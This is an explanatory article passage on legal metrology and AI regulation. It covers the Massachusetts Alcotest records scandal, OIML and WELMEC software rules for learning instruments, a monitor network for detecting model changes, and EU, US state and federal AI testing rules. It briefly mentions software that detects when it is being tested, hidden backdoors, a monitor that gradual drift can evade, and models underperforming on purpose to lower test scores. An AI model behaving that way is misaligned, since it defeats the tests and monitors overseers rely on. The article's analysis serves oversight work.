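Massachusetts began using a newer model, the Alcotest 9510, in June 2011. The Office of Alcohol Testing, a unit of the state police laboratory, had to certify every device annually. It had no written procedure for certification until September 2014, and its scientists passed on the method by word of mouth. In 2017 a judge hearing some 600 consolidated cases found that the Alcotest 9510 could produce reliable results, but that the office's certification before September 2014 had not produced them.

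The judge had ordered the office to hand over all its certification worksheets. It produced 1,976, of which 11 (0.6%) recorded a failed calibration, and intentionally withheld another 432 that recorded failures. With those included, 443 of 2,408 worksheets (18%) recorded failures. The head of the office considered the failed attempts irrelevant because police used only devices that had eventually passed. But the office would let a device rest after a failure and then try again, and a pass on the second attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Without the missing worksheets, a defendant could not know whether a device had failed before it passed.

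The Supreme Judicial Court ruled in 2023 that the office's misconduct had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants. It barred the use of any Alcotest 9510 results from June 1, 2011, to April 18, 2019, in pending and future prosecutions. By the end date, the state had met a judge's conditions, which included applying for accreditation, training staff to recognise evidence that helps the defence, and publishing the office's procedures for disclosing documents.

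Defendants who had pleaded guilty no longer had to prove misconduct in their own case, but they still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about the misconduct. Lindsey Hallinan met this test. Her lawyer had advised her that she could not win because her reading was 0.23%. Others have failed. In *Commonwealth vs. D.H.* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court rejected a request for a new trial from a man who had pleaded guilty in 2017. The Supreme Judicial Court declined to dismiss all the cases because prosecutors can prove drunk driving with other evidence, such as police observations.

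A reading's legal force therefore depended on more than the sensor. While Massachusetts was excluding eight years of results from the Alcotest 9510, the Bavarian decision in Gesetze Bayern treated the German version of the same model as a standardised procedure. The American results were excluded because of the laboratory's methods and missing records, which a driver's printout would not have shown. Even the court order did not get OAT to produce the failed worksheets. In August 2017, defence lawyers learned how many were missing when an OAT scientist testified in a separate case and a public records request returned far more documents than the office had given the judge.

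## How does legal metrology treat software that updates or learns?

The New Jersey Supreme Court's orders on the Alcotest's software, such as requiring a version number on every printout, concerned a single instrument. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), known as D 31, contains similar rules for all instruments that contain software. It is guidance for the committees that write OIML's Recommendations. They apply it only when they write or revise a Recommendation, so it does not change the 2006 text on shop scales.

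The 2023 edition of D 31 is still current. The project group finished it quickly to give guidance on new technologies, and several countries wanted another revision immediately. OIML's proposal for that revision, *Revision of D 31:2023 General requirements for software-controlled measuring instruments* (2023), mainly concerns the structure and clarity of the text and does not mention AI. A second draft was due by June 2025, but OIML did not post draft 2.1 until October 19, 2026, with a deadline of November 9.

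In Europe, WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026) gives advice on meeting the software requirements of the two directives on measuring instruments. WELMEC rebuilt this edition around "assets", the things in an instrument that need protection: the software, parameters (stored settings), measurement data and results, inscriptions, and evidence of any intervention. A manufacturer can adopt a ready-made protection from the companion guide, *Acceptable Solutions* (2026), or devise its own and justify it with a risk assessment. Examiners who run into problems with the new approach can use the 2025 edition for another 18 months.

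### What the rules require

Legally relevant software consists of the modules that are subject to legal control. In the 15 kg shop scale, these modules calculate and display the weight and the price. A program that shows advertisements on the same screen can stay outside legal control if the manufacturer separates it from the rest. Separation requires a protective interface, which passes on documented commands and discards all others. The advertising program may read the weight only after the scale has displayed it, and it must not delay the weighing. If the manufacturer cannot separate the two, all the software is legally relevant. Separation lets the manufacturer update the advertising program at any time without a new verification.

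Legally relevant software needs a unique identification that an inspector can read from the instrument and compare with the type certificate. Any change to the software requires a new identification. At the normal risk level a version number is enough, although somebody could alter the code without changing the number. For a raised risk level, OIML's example is a checksum, which the instrument calculates from the code itself. A cryptographic hash is a stronger kind of checksum. It turns a file of any size into a short string that changes completely if one digit in the file changes, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible.

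Identification shows which software an instrument contains, but not whether the software is correct. An Alcotest with the memory error could still have displayed the version the authorities had approved.

D 31 also prohibits hidden or undocumented functions. The manufacturer must describe every command and its effect, and attest that the software has no undocumented features such as backdoors. Examiners can only partly verify this, because trying commands at random will not usually reveal an undocumented one. At the normal examination level, they rely on the manufacturer's documents and on functional tests. They analyse the source code only at the extended level. Software that recognises when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's did, would break this rule in a measuring instrument, but a normal examination could easily miss it.

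Finally, the instrument must either prevent changes to its software and parameters or keep evidence of them. A physical seal on the housing can do this, and so can two kinds of software seal. An event counter goes up by one whenever somebody changes a protected parameter, and nobody can reset it. If the number marked on the scale is 14 and the counter shows 15, the scale is legally equivalent to one with a broken seal. An audit trail logs the time of each change, the parameter, and its old and new values. It could show that on March 3 somebody changed the weight for a sensor voltage of 1.75 mV from 2.50 kg to 2.55 kg. When the log is full, the instrument must delete the oldest entry or refuse further changes until somebody breaks a seal.

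An instrument may also have to check its own software. In OIML's example, it calculates a checksum of its code at every start and stops working if the result differs from the stored value. A heat meter would miss consumption if it stopped, so it repeats the check at intervals and reports an error instead. Under WELMEC's guide, an instrument that detects an unauthorised change to its software or parameters must make clear that its results are invalid.

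### Verified and traced updates

Suppose a manufacturer finds a rounding error in the price calculation of 10,000 scales already in shops. It must first get the corrected software approved, because instruments may run only versions that the type certificate lists. It can then install the software in one of two ways, if national rules and the Recommendation for the instrument allow both:

| Step | Verified update | Traced update |
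|---|---|---|
| Loading | On site or over a network | On site or over a network, with the owner's consent if national law requires it |
| Checking the new software | A person on site should check that the installation succeeded | The scale automatically checks that the file is intact and comes from the certificate holder |
| Evidence of the change | A broken physical or electronic seal | An entry in the audit trail |
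| If the check fails | Somebody loads and installs the software again | The scale discards the file, then keeps the old version or stops measuring |
| Return to legal use | After a new verification and resealing | As soon as the scale activates the software |

After a verified update, an inspector checks the software's identity, the parameters and the seals, and may also test the scale with reference weights. If one inspector can verify ten scales a day, verifying 10,000 scales takes 1,000 working days. A traced update does not require any of these checks.

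Its security depends on a digital signature, which the manufacturer creates with a secret key and the scale checks with the matching public key. Software from anyone else fails the check. The scale stores the new file but activates it only after it passes, so the old version remains available. The audit trail records every attempt, including failures, with the time, the old and new versions and, if known, the source. It must have room for all updates between at least two successive verifications. "Traced" refers to this record, not to traceability to measurement standards.

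A traced update must not affect existing parameters. For example, correcting how a scale rounds prices doesn't change the setting that converts 1.75 mV to 2.50 kg, so the last test with weights is still good evidence that the scale is accurate. An update that changed this setting would in effect readjust the scale, and only another test could show whether it was still accurate. OIML therefore recommends a verified update whenever calibration settings are involved.

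The signature and the log show where the software came from, but not whether it works. The faulty Alcotest program came from the manufacturer and would have passed both checks. A traced update therefore depends on someone properly examining the new version. OIML lets its committees prescribe extra tests to confirm that such updates do not change the parameters.

European law leaves the update procedure to the member states, as Thiel notes, although WELMEC has published a common one. If a software change is not meant to trigger a new verification, WELMEC's 2026 guide requires a log entry with the time, the software's identity before and after the change and, if available, its source. For a parameter change, the entry must include at least the time and the parameter's name. D 31 also requires the old and new values, which an inspector needs to tell how large the change was.

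Remote verification can reduce the number of visits needed for verified updates and periodic checks. The inspector's computer sends the instrument a random number, the instrument calculates a checksum from that number and its own code, and the computer compares the result with the expected one. Because the number is new each time, the instrument cannot send back a stored result. The inspector can also read the audit trail and the parameters remotely, and a scale with a built-in weight can test its own weighing. Remote verification covers only part of the work if some requirements need a person on site, for example to check a physical seal or look for damage to the display. Whether it is allowed depends on national law.

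### Instruments that learn

D 31 distinguishes two kinds of legally relevant parameter. A type-specific parameter has the same value in every instrument of a type, and the type evaluation fixes it. OIML's example is the range of liquid viscosities for which a turbine flow meter is suitable. A device-specific parameter depends on the individual instrument. The setting that links 1.75 mV to 2.50 kg is device-specific because no two load cells are exactly alike.

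A dynamic module is a software module whose behaviour depends on predefined device-specific parameters that may change during use. It can contain a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between layers, until the network gives mostly correct answers. A dynamic module can keep adjusting the weights after an inspector has verified the instrument.

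Learning is almost the reverse of a traced update, because the program stays the same and only the parameters change. Changing a legally relevant parameter may ordinarily require a new verification, depending on national law. OIML requires the audit trail to record what caused each change, such as the instrument's learning function, so that dynamic modules can be exempted.

Suppose a police speed meter uses a neural network to tell cars from trucks, because trucks have a lower speed limit. The network has a fixed structure, but its weights change from time to time. In D 31's example of such a network, a version number identifies the structure and the rest of the software, and a hash calculated over all the weights in a fixed order identifies the weights. The log might look like this:

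| Date | Event | Version | Hash begins with |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Verification | 3.0 | a41f |
| June 8 | Learning function changes the weights | 3.0 | 07c9 |
| June 15 | Learning function changes the weights | 3.0 | e2b6 |

The instrument or an external archive must also keep the weights file for each hash for as long as national law requires. If a driver disputes a fine from June 10, an expert can request the file for 07c9 and recalculate the hash to check that the file is unaltered. The expert can then load those weights into version 3.0 and process the photograph again, since the weights from June 1 or June 15 might classify the same vehicle differently. OIML offers this solution for the normal risk level and gives no equivalent for a raised one.

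Such a record can form part of a snapshot, OIML's term for a static representation of a dynamic module at one moment. A snapshot can include the network's structure, its current weights and the history of their changes. Examiners can test only a snapshot, and the module may change afterwards. The manufacturer must therefore describe the training process and training data, and supply a method for checking that instruments in use still conform to their type. Any result that a dynamic module helped to produce must be marked as such.

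OIML also warns that the usual assumptions about performance between tested points may not hold for dynamic modules. Testing a shop scale with a few loads is a good guide to how it behaves at loads in between, but a neural network that correctly classifies a truck in sunshine and in heavy rain may fail in light fog.

### When learning requires recertification

In 2025, Thiel, who works at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, analysed when a learning instrument would need a new certificate. The analysis starts from the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the guide, a software update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, or if it creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. The EU's 2024 AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep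 learning. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and they were evaluated in the conformity assessment.

This gives three cases for measuring instruments. In the first, learning changes only device-specific parameters, not the instrument's function. Thiel compares this to the daily recalibration that some instruments already perform. It needs no recertification, provided that the instrument documents the changes. In the second, learning alters type-specific parameters or the network's structure, for instance by adding a layer. The manufacturer then needs a new certificate and must distribute the change as a software update. The Measuring Instruments Directive does not allow a single instrument to make such a change by itself. In the third, the AI is separate from the legally relevant software and can learn freely.

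Much therefore depends on how authorities classify a network's weights, and OIML's publications differ. D 31 describes the changing parameters of a dynamic module as device-specific. *Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, an online page by OIML's subgroup on AI, describes the weights of deep learning models as type-specific, which would mean that any learning in use requires recertification. One way to reconcile the two is to treat weights as type-specific if the factory fixes them for every instrument, and as device-specific if each instrument adapts its own.

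These rules were ahead of the technology. Thiel reported in July 2025 that no self-adapting measuring instruments existed. The AI modules then in use had been trained before sale, and manufacturers changed them through software updates that needed recertification. Thiel expected WELMEC to adopt OIML's rules on learning soon. WELMEC's 2026 guide takes many definitions from D 31, but not those of "dynamic module" and "snapshot".

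Learning could also reproduce the soft fraud found in fuel pumps. An algorithm that optimised a seller's revenue could move a meter's error towards the edge of the permitted range while keeping every reading legal. Thiel points out that the directive prohibits this, and expects the conformity assessment to detect it. That is plausible for a fixed algorithm, but only a later check could detect a bias that developed after the assessment.

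The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems mostly don't apply to measuring instruments. One way an AI system can count as high-risk is through the product laws listed in Annex I, which cover machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices, among others. The system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product. Annex I includes neither the Measuring Instruments Directive nor the directive on non-automatic scales. Thiel gives no reason for the omission, but it is likely because this part of the Act concerns products that can injure people, whereas a faulty meter usually costs them money.

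The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For infrastructure such as the electricity supply, the Act covers only safety components, and a meter that records consumption for billing isn't one. The law enforcement entries cover uses such as lie detection and predicting who will offend, but not measuring speed or breath alcohol. Thiel therefore concludes that instruments under the two directives are generally not high-risk. The OIML subgroup's page wrongly attributes the opposite view on smart meters to Thiel.

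An instrument can still fall under both sets of rules if it contains an additional AI module for one of the listed uses. The manufacturer might then need two certificates from different bodies. Thiel recommends software separation for this case too, so that each body examines only its own part.

### Checking what a learning module does

An inspector can learn a lot from a simple instrument's parameter log. If 1.75 mV now stands for 2.55 kg instead of 2.50 kg, dividing the new figure by the old one shows that the scale reads 2% high. An inspector can't do this with a list of a model's million weights. OIML's subgroup on AI acknowledges that knowing a model's parameters is not enough to assess its performance in complex scenarios, and calls this a "black-box" dilemma for conformity assessment. The new subgroup is to write online guidance on AI and wants to work closely with the D 31 project,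 according to the OIML Bulletin (2026).

Esche, Ho and colleagues (2025), a German team, tested D 31's method and proposed an alternative in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*. The first author, Marko Esche of PTB, runs the secretariat of OIML's software subcommittee. The team built a network that sorts pictures into cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, as a speed meter might. They retrained it four times, adding 1,000 images each time, and recorded a description of its structure and a hash of its 1.15 million weights.

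The method worked as a seal, because each retraining produced a new hash. But the hash did not show how much had changed. The team also trained a network of the same structure to recognise horses and birds as well as cars and trucks. It had the same structural description as the vehicle network but a different hash, as an ordinary retraining would also have produced. An inspector with only these identifiers could not have told an improved vehicle classifier from one that no longer classified vehicles properly.

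To find out, the inspector would need the stored weights, which took up 92.83 MB for each version of the network. An instrument that learned once a week would need about 4.8 GB of storage a year. These files use around 80 bytes per weight, but a common number format needs only four, so a more compact file could reduce the yearly total to about 0.24 GB. Storage is therefore a smaller obstacle than testing each version.

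The proposed alternative is a second network that monitors the first. During an initial period in which the first network does not change, the monitor learns to imitate it from its inputs and outputs. Afterwards, the monitor predicts the first network's answer to every new image, and software counts how often the two agree over a moving window of recent images. In the experiment, agreement could fall by 3% from its initial level before the monitor issued a warning. While agreement stays above the threshold, the monitor continues to learn from the first network's new answers. An authority could use this method without access to the first network's weights.

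| Change to the vehicle classifier | Hash of the weights | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Four retrainings with more vehicle images | New hash each time | No warning |
| Replacement by a larger network for the same task | New hash | No warning |
| Replacement by a network trained on horses, birds, cars and trucks | New hash | Warning: agreement fell below 40% |

The monitor thus flagged the abrupt switch to another task but not the harmless changes. However, Esche and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss even a complete replacement if the change is gradual. For example, the network in a speed meter might slowly start to classify more large cars as trucks. The monitor would learn the new classifications too, so its output would still match the network's while more and more drivers received wrongful fines.

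Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because the monitor is never given the correct answers and so imitates the first network's mistakes too. When the team applied it to a standard network of a different design, its outputs matched that network's on only about 77% of images. The experiments covered only image classification. The monitor needs about as much computing power as the network it checks, although it can run later on stored data.

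Periodic verification would compare the module with an external reference. In *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, Zeuner and Couvreur (2025) of METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, argue that AI applications in metrology need checks before use and at intervals afterwards, because their behaviour can change soon after they enter service. Their 15-step scheme examines the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the user's competence in each of five phases, from design to disposal. During operation, for example, testers would compare the AI's output with real data.

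The scheme was still under development in September 2025, and it sets no error limits or intervals. It also lets whoever commissions the test supply the list of requirements, because official standards take longer to write than AI products take to change. That would speed up testing, but a manufacturer that commissions its own test could leave out the requirements its product is likely to fail, whereas under an OIML Recommendation every manufacturer has to meet the same requirements.

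D 31 also mentions that national authorities could build their own data sets for testing instruments in the field, particularly those with dynamic modules. For the speed meter, this might be 1,000 photographs of vehicles that people have already classified correctly. If the network got 20 wrong at its first verification and 60 a year later, the authority would see the gradual deterioration that the monitor missed. It would have to keep the photographs secret so that nobody could train the network on them. The result would still describe the network only as it was when tested, so the authority would need to decide how soon to test again. For water meters, it can base that decision on tests of old meters from the water supply network, but no such data exist for instruments that learn.

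## Which legal duties on AI developers rest on tests?

A speed meter that contains a neural network must still keep its errors within limits its manufacturer did not choose. Companies that train large AI models face few such limits. By late 2026, the European Union, three American states and the US government had rules that involve testing these models, but their requirements differ a good deal.

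Suppose a parliament wants to regulate shop scales. It could create a reporting duty, which requires shopkeepers to test their scales and send in the results. It could require a self-set threshold, an error limit that each shopkeeper chooses, posts on the counter and must keep to. Or it could set a fixed level and ban any scale that is wrong by more than 5 g at 2.5 kg. Legal metrology relies on fixed levels because only they give customers the same protection in every shop.

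### "Appropriate" accuracy for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act mentions legal metrology. In the European Commission's online edition, *Recital 74* cites the two directives on measuring instruments as laws that make measurements accurate and trade fair. Under the same recital, the Commission should work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for AI. Recitals only explain a law's purpose, but the second paragraph of *Article 15* makes this a binding duty for the Commission, though not for developers.

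The rest of Article 15 sets developers' own duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare that level and its method of measurement in the instructions for use. One provider might declare that its software agrees with experienced recruiters in 85% of cases, and another might declare 70%. The article sets no standard for judging whether either figure is appropriate. But a customer who finds only 60% agreement can show that the declaration was wrong, so in practice the duty works much like a threshold that the provider sets for itself.

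Technical standards could supply the missing numbers, as they do for electricity meters. They are late. The EU gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including testing |
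| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to evaluate those models and fine their providers |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under the product laws listed in Annex I |

Article 15 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the Commission's duty to encourage benchmarks does not formally apply until December 2027. The Commission can still work on them now.

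The Omnibus also created something close to type approval. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, becomes responsible for testing some high-risk systems before they go on sale, but only where the Act requires an outside assessment. These are mainly systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. Notified bodies do the testing and the provider pays. Among the sensitive uses in Annex III, the Omnibus lists only biometric systems, such as face recognition, as a field for notified bodies. The notified bodies will also have to work out what level of accuracy is appropriate.

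### Testing duties for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's testing duties apply to the most advanced of these, which it calls models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate such a model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article sets no score that a model must reach or stay below. Finck (2025), a legal analysis of Articles 15 and 55, found shortcomings in their provisions on robustness and cybersecurity and was intended to inform the standards and benchmarks still to come.

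Until a European standard exists, providers can show compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that uses other means has to convince the Commission that they are adequate.

The Code applies Article 55 by having each company set its own threshold for acceptable risk. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, the company defines tiers by what a model can do and states the precautions each tier requires. It then evaluates the model, decides by its own criteria whether the risk is acceptable, and reports to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. By signing, it promises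 not to proceed if the risk isn't acceptable.

Suppose one developer decides that a model needs stronger protection once it solves 40 of 100 tasks that involve breaking into a simulated company network, and another sets the threshold at 60. A model that solves 50 would get stronger protection at the first company but not at the second, even though both followed their frameworks. The AI Office can object that 60 is too high, but the Code does not set a threshold that it can cite.

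### The Commission's own evaluations

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test general-purpose models itself. *Article 92* allows it to do so to check a provider's compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the separate power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't judge compliance without knowing how a company trained and tested its model.

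The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, whereas in type approval the manufacturer chooses the specimen to be tested.

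The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could read the questions and train its next model on them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

A bad test result has no automatic consequence. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request precautions if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement of the Act. Providers can be fined for breaking the Act or defying the Commission, but not for a test score. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan,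 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

These are strong powers for a small office. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Why the law counts computing operations

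The European Parliament's overview, *AI Act* (2025), describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which are to be evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

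A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations per weight for every token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 18 trillion tokens the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the provider has to notify the Commission, even though the two models would probably have similar abilities.

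The European Commission defends the compute threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, meaning those that match or exceed the best so far. Training at this scale costs tens of millions, so small companies rarely reach it. A company can also calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Unlike a test score, this figure doesn't depend on how a test is set up, and the model can't lower it by performing badly on purpose.

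The main complaint about the threshold is that it is out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In October 2025, the European Commission's research arm published six studies, some of them on compute thresholds and benchmarks, according to *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (MLex, 2025). The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but the text of July 27, 2026,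 still had the original figure.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations would solve only half of the problem. It would exempt many ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of the capable models that are trained efficiently. If better training methods achieve the same ability with a tenth of the computing, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁵ operations takes 3 × 10²⁴ and falls below the current threshold, though it is no less capable.

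Training compute is a proxy for capability, as breath alcohol is for blood alcohol. The EU treats compute as evidence of the property its law is about, much as New Jersey treats a breath reading. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The provider has to prove this, but unlike a driver who disputes a breathalyzer reading, it has the best information about the technology in question. California's law, like Germany's separate breath limit, makes the proxy itself part of the rule. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the model can do. The comparison is limited because the capability that developers get from 10²⁵ operations changes from year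 to year, while the ratio of blood to breath alcohol doesn't.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

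The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Tests cannot measure that harm before release, and the developer decides which test results would indicate it.

SB 53 also lets developers set the consequences of a bad test result in their own frameworks. If a developer's framework requires stronger security before the release of a model above the threshold, and the developer releases the model without it, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The same release would not be a violation if the framework did not require the stronger security. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, regardless of what their frameworks require.

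New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, reports that the act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could make a big difference, because under the other two laws the state mostly has to rely on the developer's own account of its test results. But where the developer sets its own thresholds, an auditor can only check whether it met them, much as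 the auditor of a scale factory checks its procedures, and can't establish whether the thresholds were strict enough.

The state laws may not last in this form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The federal benchmark and the withdrawn models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. A model that meets the classified level becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners", such as operators of critical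 infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

The scheme is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasises that the order expressly disclaims any licensing or permit requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless sees mandatory implications in the order, and calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

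Of these schemes, this one comes closest to a capability threshold set by the state. Government agencies choose the test and the level, and the level is the same for every participating developer, but the public doesn't know what the test or the level is. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

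Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training their models on them, but keeping the level secret is harder to justify. A scale manufacturer can read the error limits in R 76, test its own product and judge roughly whether it will pass before applying. It can also tell whether the authority has treated a competitor more leniently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related objection, that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centres.

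The government took its strongest action that summer outside the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these events. The withdrawal came more than seven weeks before the White House declared the testing framework final, so it can't have rested on a result under that framework. Developers therefore faced both a voluntary benchmark with mild consequences and a compulsory power with severe consequences and no published threshold.

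### How few duties set a fixed level

The table sorts the main duties by who tests, against what, and what happens next.

| Rule | Who tests | Against what | After a bad result | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Provider, and for some systems a notified body | "Appropriate" accuracy, with a declared figure | The provider must correct the system | Mostly self-set |
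| EU, Article 55 alone | Provider, and the Commission if it chooses | No stated level | The provider must reduce the risk, and the Commission can seek restrictions | Reporting, with a general duty to reduce risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Provider | Its own risk tiers | Precautions, or no release | Self-set |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developer, with an independent audit in Illinois from 2028 | Its own published framework | Whatever the framework prescribes | Reporting and self-set |
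| US order | Government agencies | Classified benchmark | Up to 30 days' government access | Fixed, but secret and voluntary |

These laws set exact figures for computation (10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations), revenue ($500 million) and time (15 days and 72 hours), but none for tested ability. Other countries' laws do not set one either. OIML's *AI Regulation*, an overview updated in October 2026, describes South Korea's law as relying on self-assessment by operators and Japan's as having no penalties.

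One new EU rule comes closer to setting a fixed level than anything in the table. Since December 2, 2026, the Digital Omnibus has prohibited providers from marketing AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any other system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". "Reproducible" implies a test that somebody can repeat, and a system that fails may not be sold. But the law sets no maximum failure rate for safeguards. A court or regulator will have to decide whether a filter that lets through 1 attempt in 10,000 is adequate, whereas an inspector testing a scale that reads 6 g high at 2.5 kg only has to look up the limit.

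Even the American benchmark works differently from a maximum permissible error. It is illegal to use a scale that exceeds its error limit, but a model that exceeds a capability threshold is usually still legal and comes under stricter rules. The threshold is more like the boundary between accuracy classes in legal metrology, where a scale with more than 10,000 intervals leaves class III and has to meet the requirements of a higher class. To create a true equivalent of a maximum permissible error, lawmakers would have to set a test result above which nobody may release a model, or a maximum failure rate for its safeguards.

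The EU could add a measured capability threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the compute figure and supplement the benchmarks when technology makes this necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This follows OIML's advice to keep technical limits out of the principal law. The Commission would still need a benchmark reliable enough to write into the delegated act.

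## Does an AI system stay the same after it has been tested?

However reliable such a benchmark was, its result would describe one model on the day of the test. Type approval has the same limit, yet it lets shops use thousands of scales for years because one specimen passed. This works because scales normally meet four conditions: copies resemble the specimen, errors change smoothly between the tested loads, wear is slow and roughly predictable, and a scale responds the same way to an inspector's weight as to a bag of apples of the same mass. AI models do better than scales on copying and, in a narrow sense, on wear, but worse on the smoothness of their errors and on behaving the same way in tests as in use.

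### Exact copies

Scales of the same type are never quite identical, and the Australian tests of load cells found that some products fall well short of what their approval requires.

A computer can copy an AI model's file of weights exactly. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 GB, but a common cryptographic hash of that file is only 64 characters long. If a laboratory publishes the hash of the file it tested, anyone with a copy can check whether it is the same file. A matching hash establishes what OIML calls integrity, the assurance that software and parameters have not undergone accidental or inadmissible changes. A scale manufacturer has to pay for tests of every unit or for audits of its factory. Neither is necessary for model weights, because the test results for one copy apply to every identical copy.

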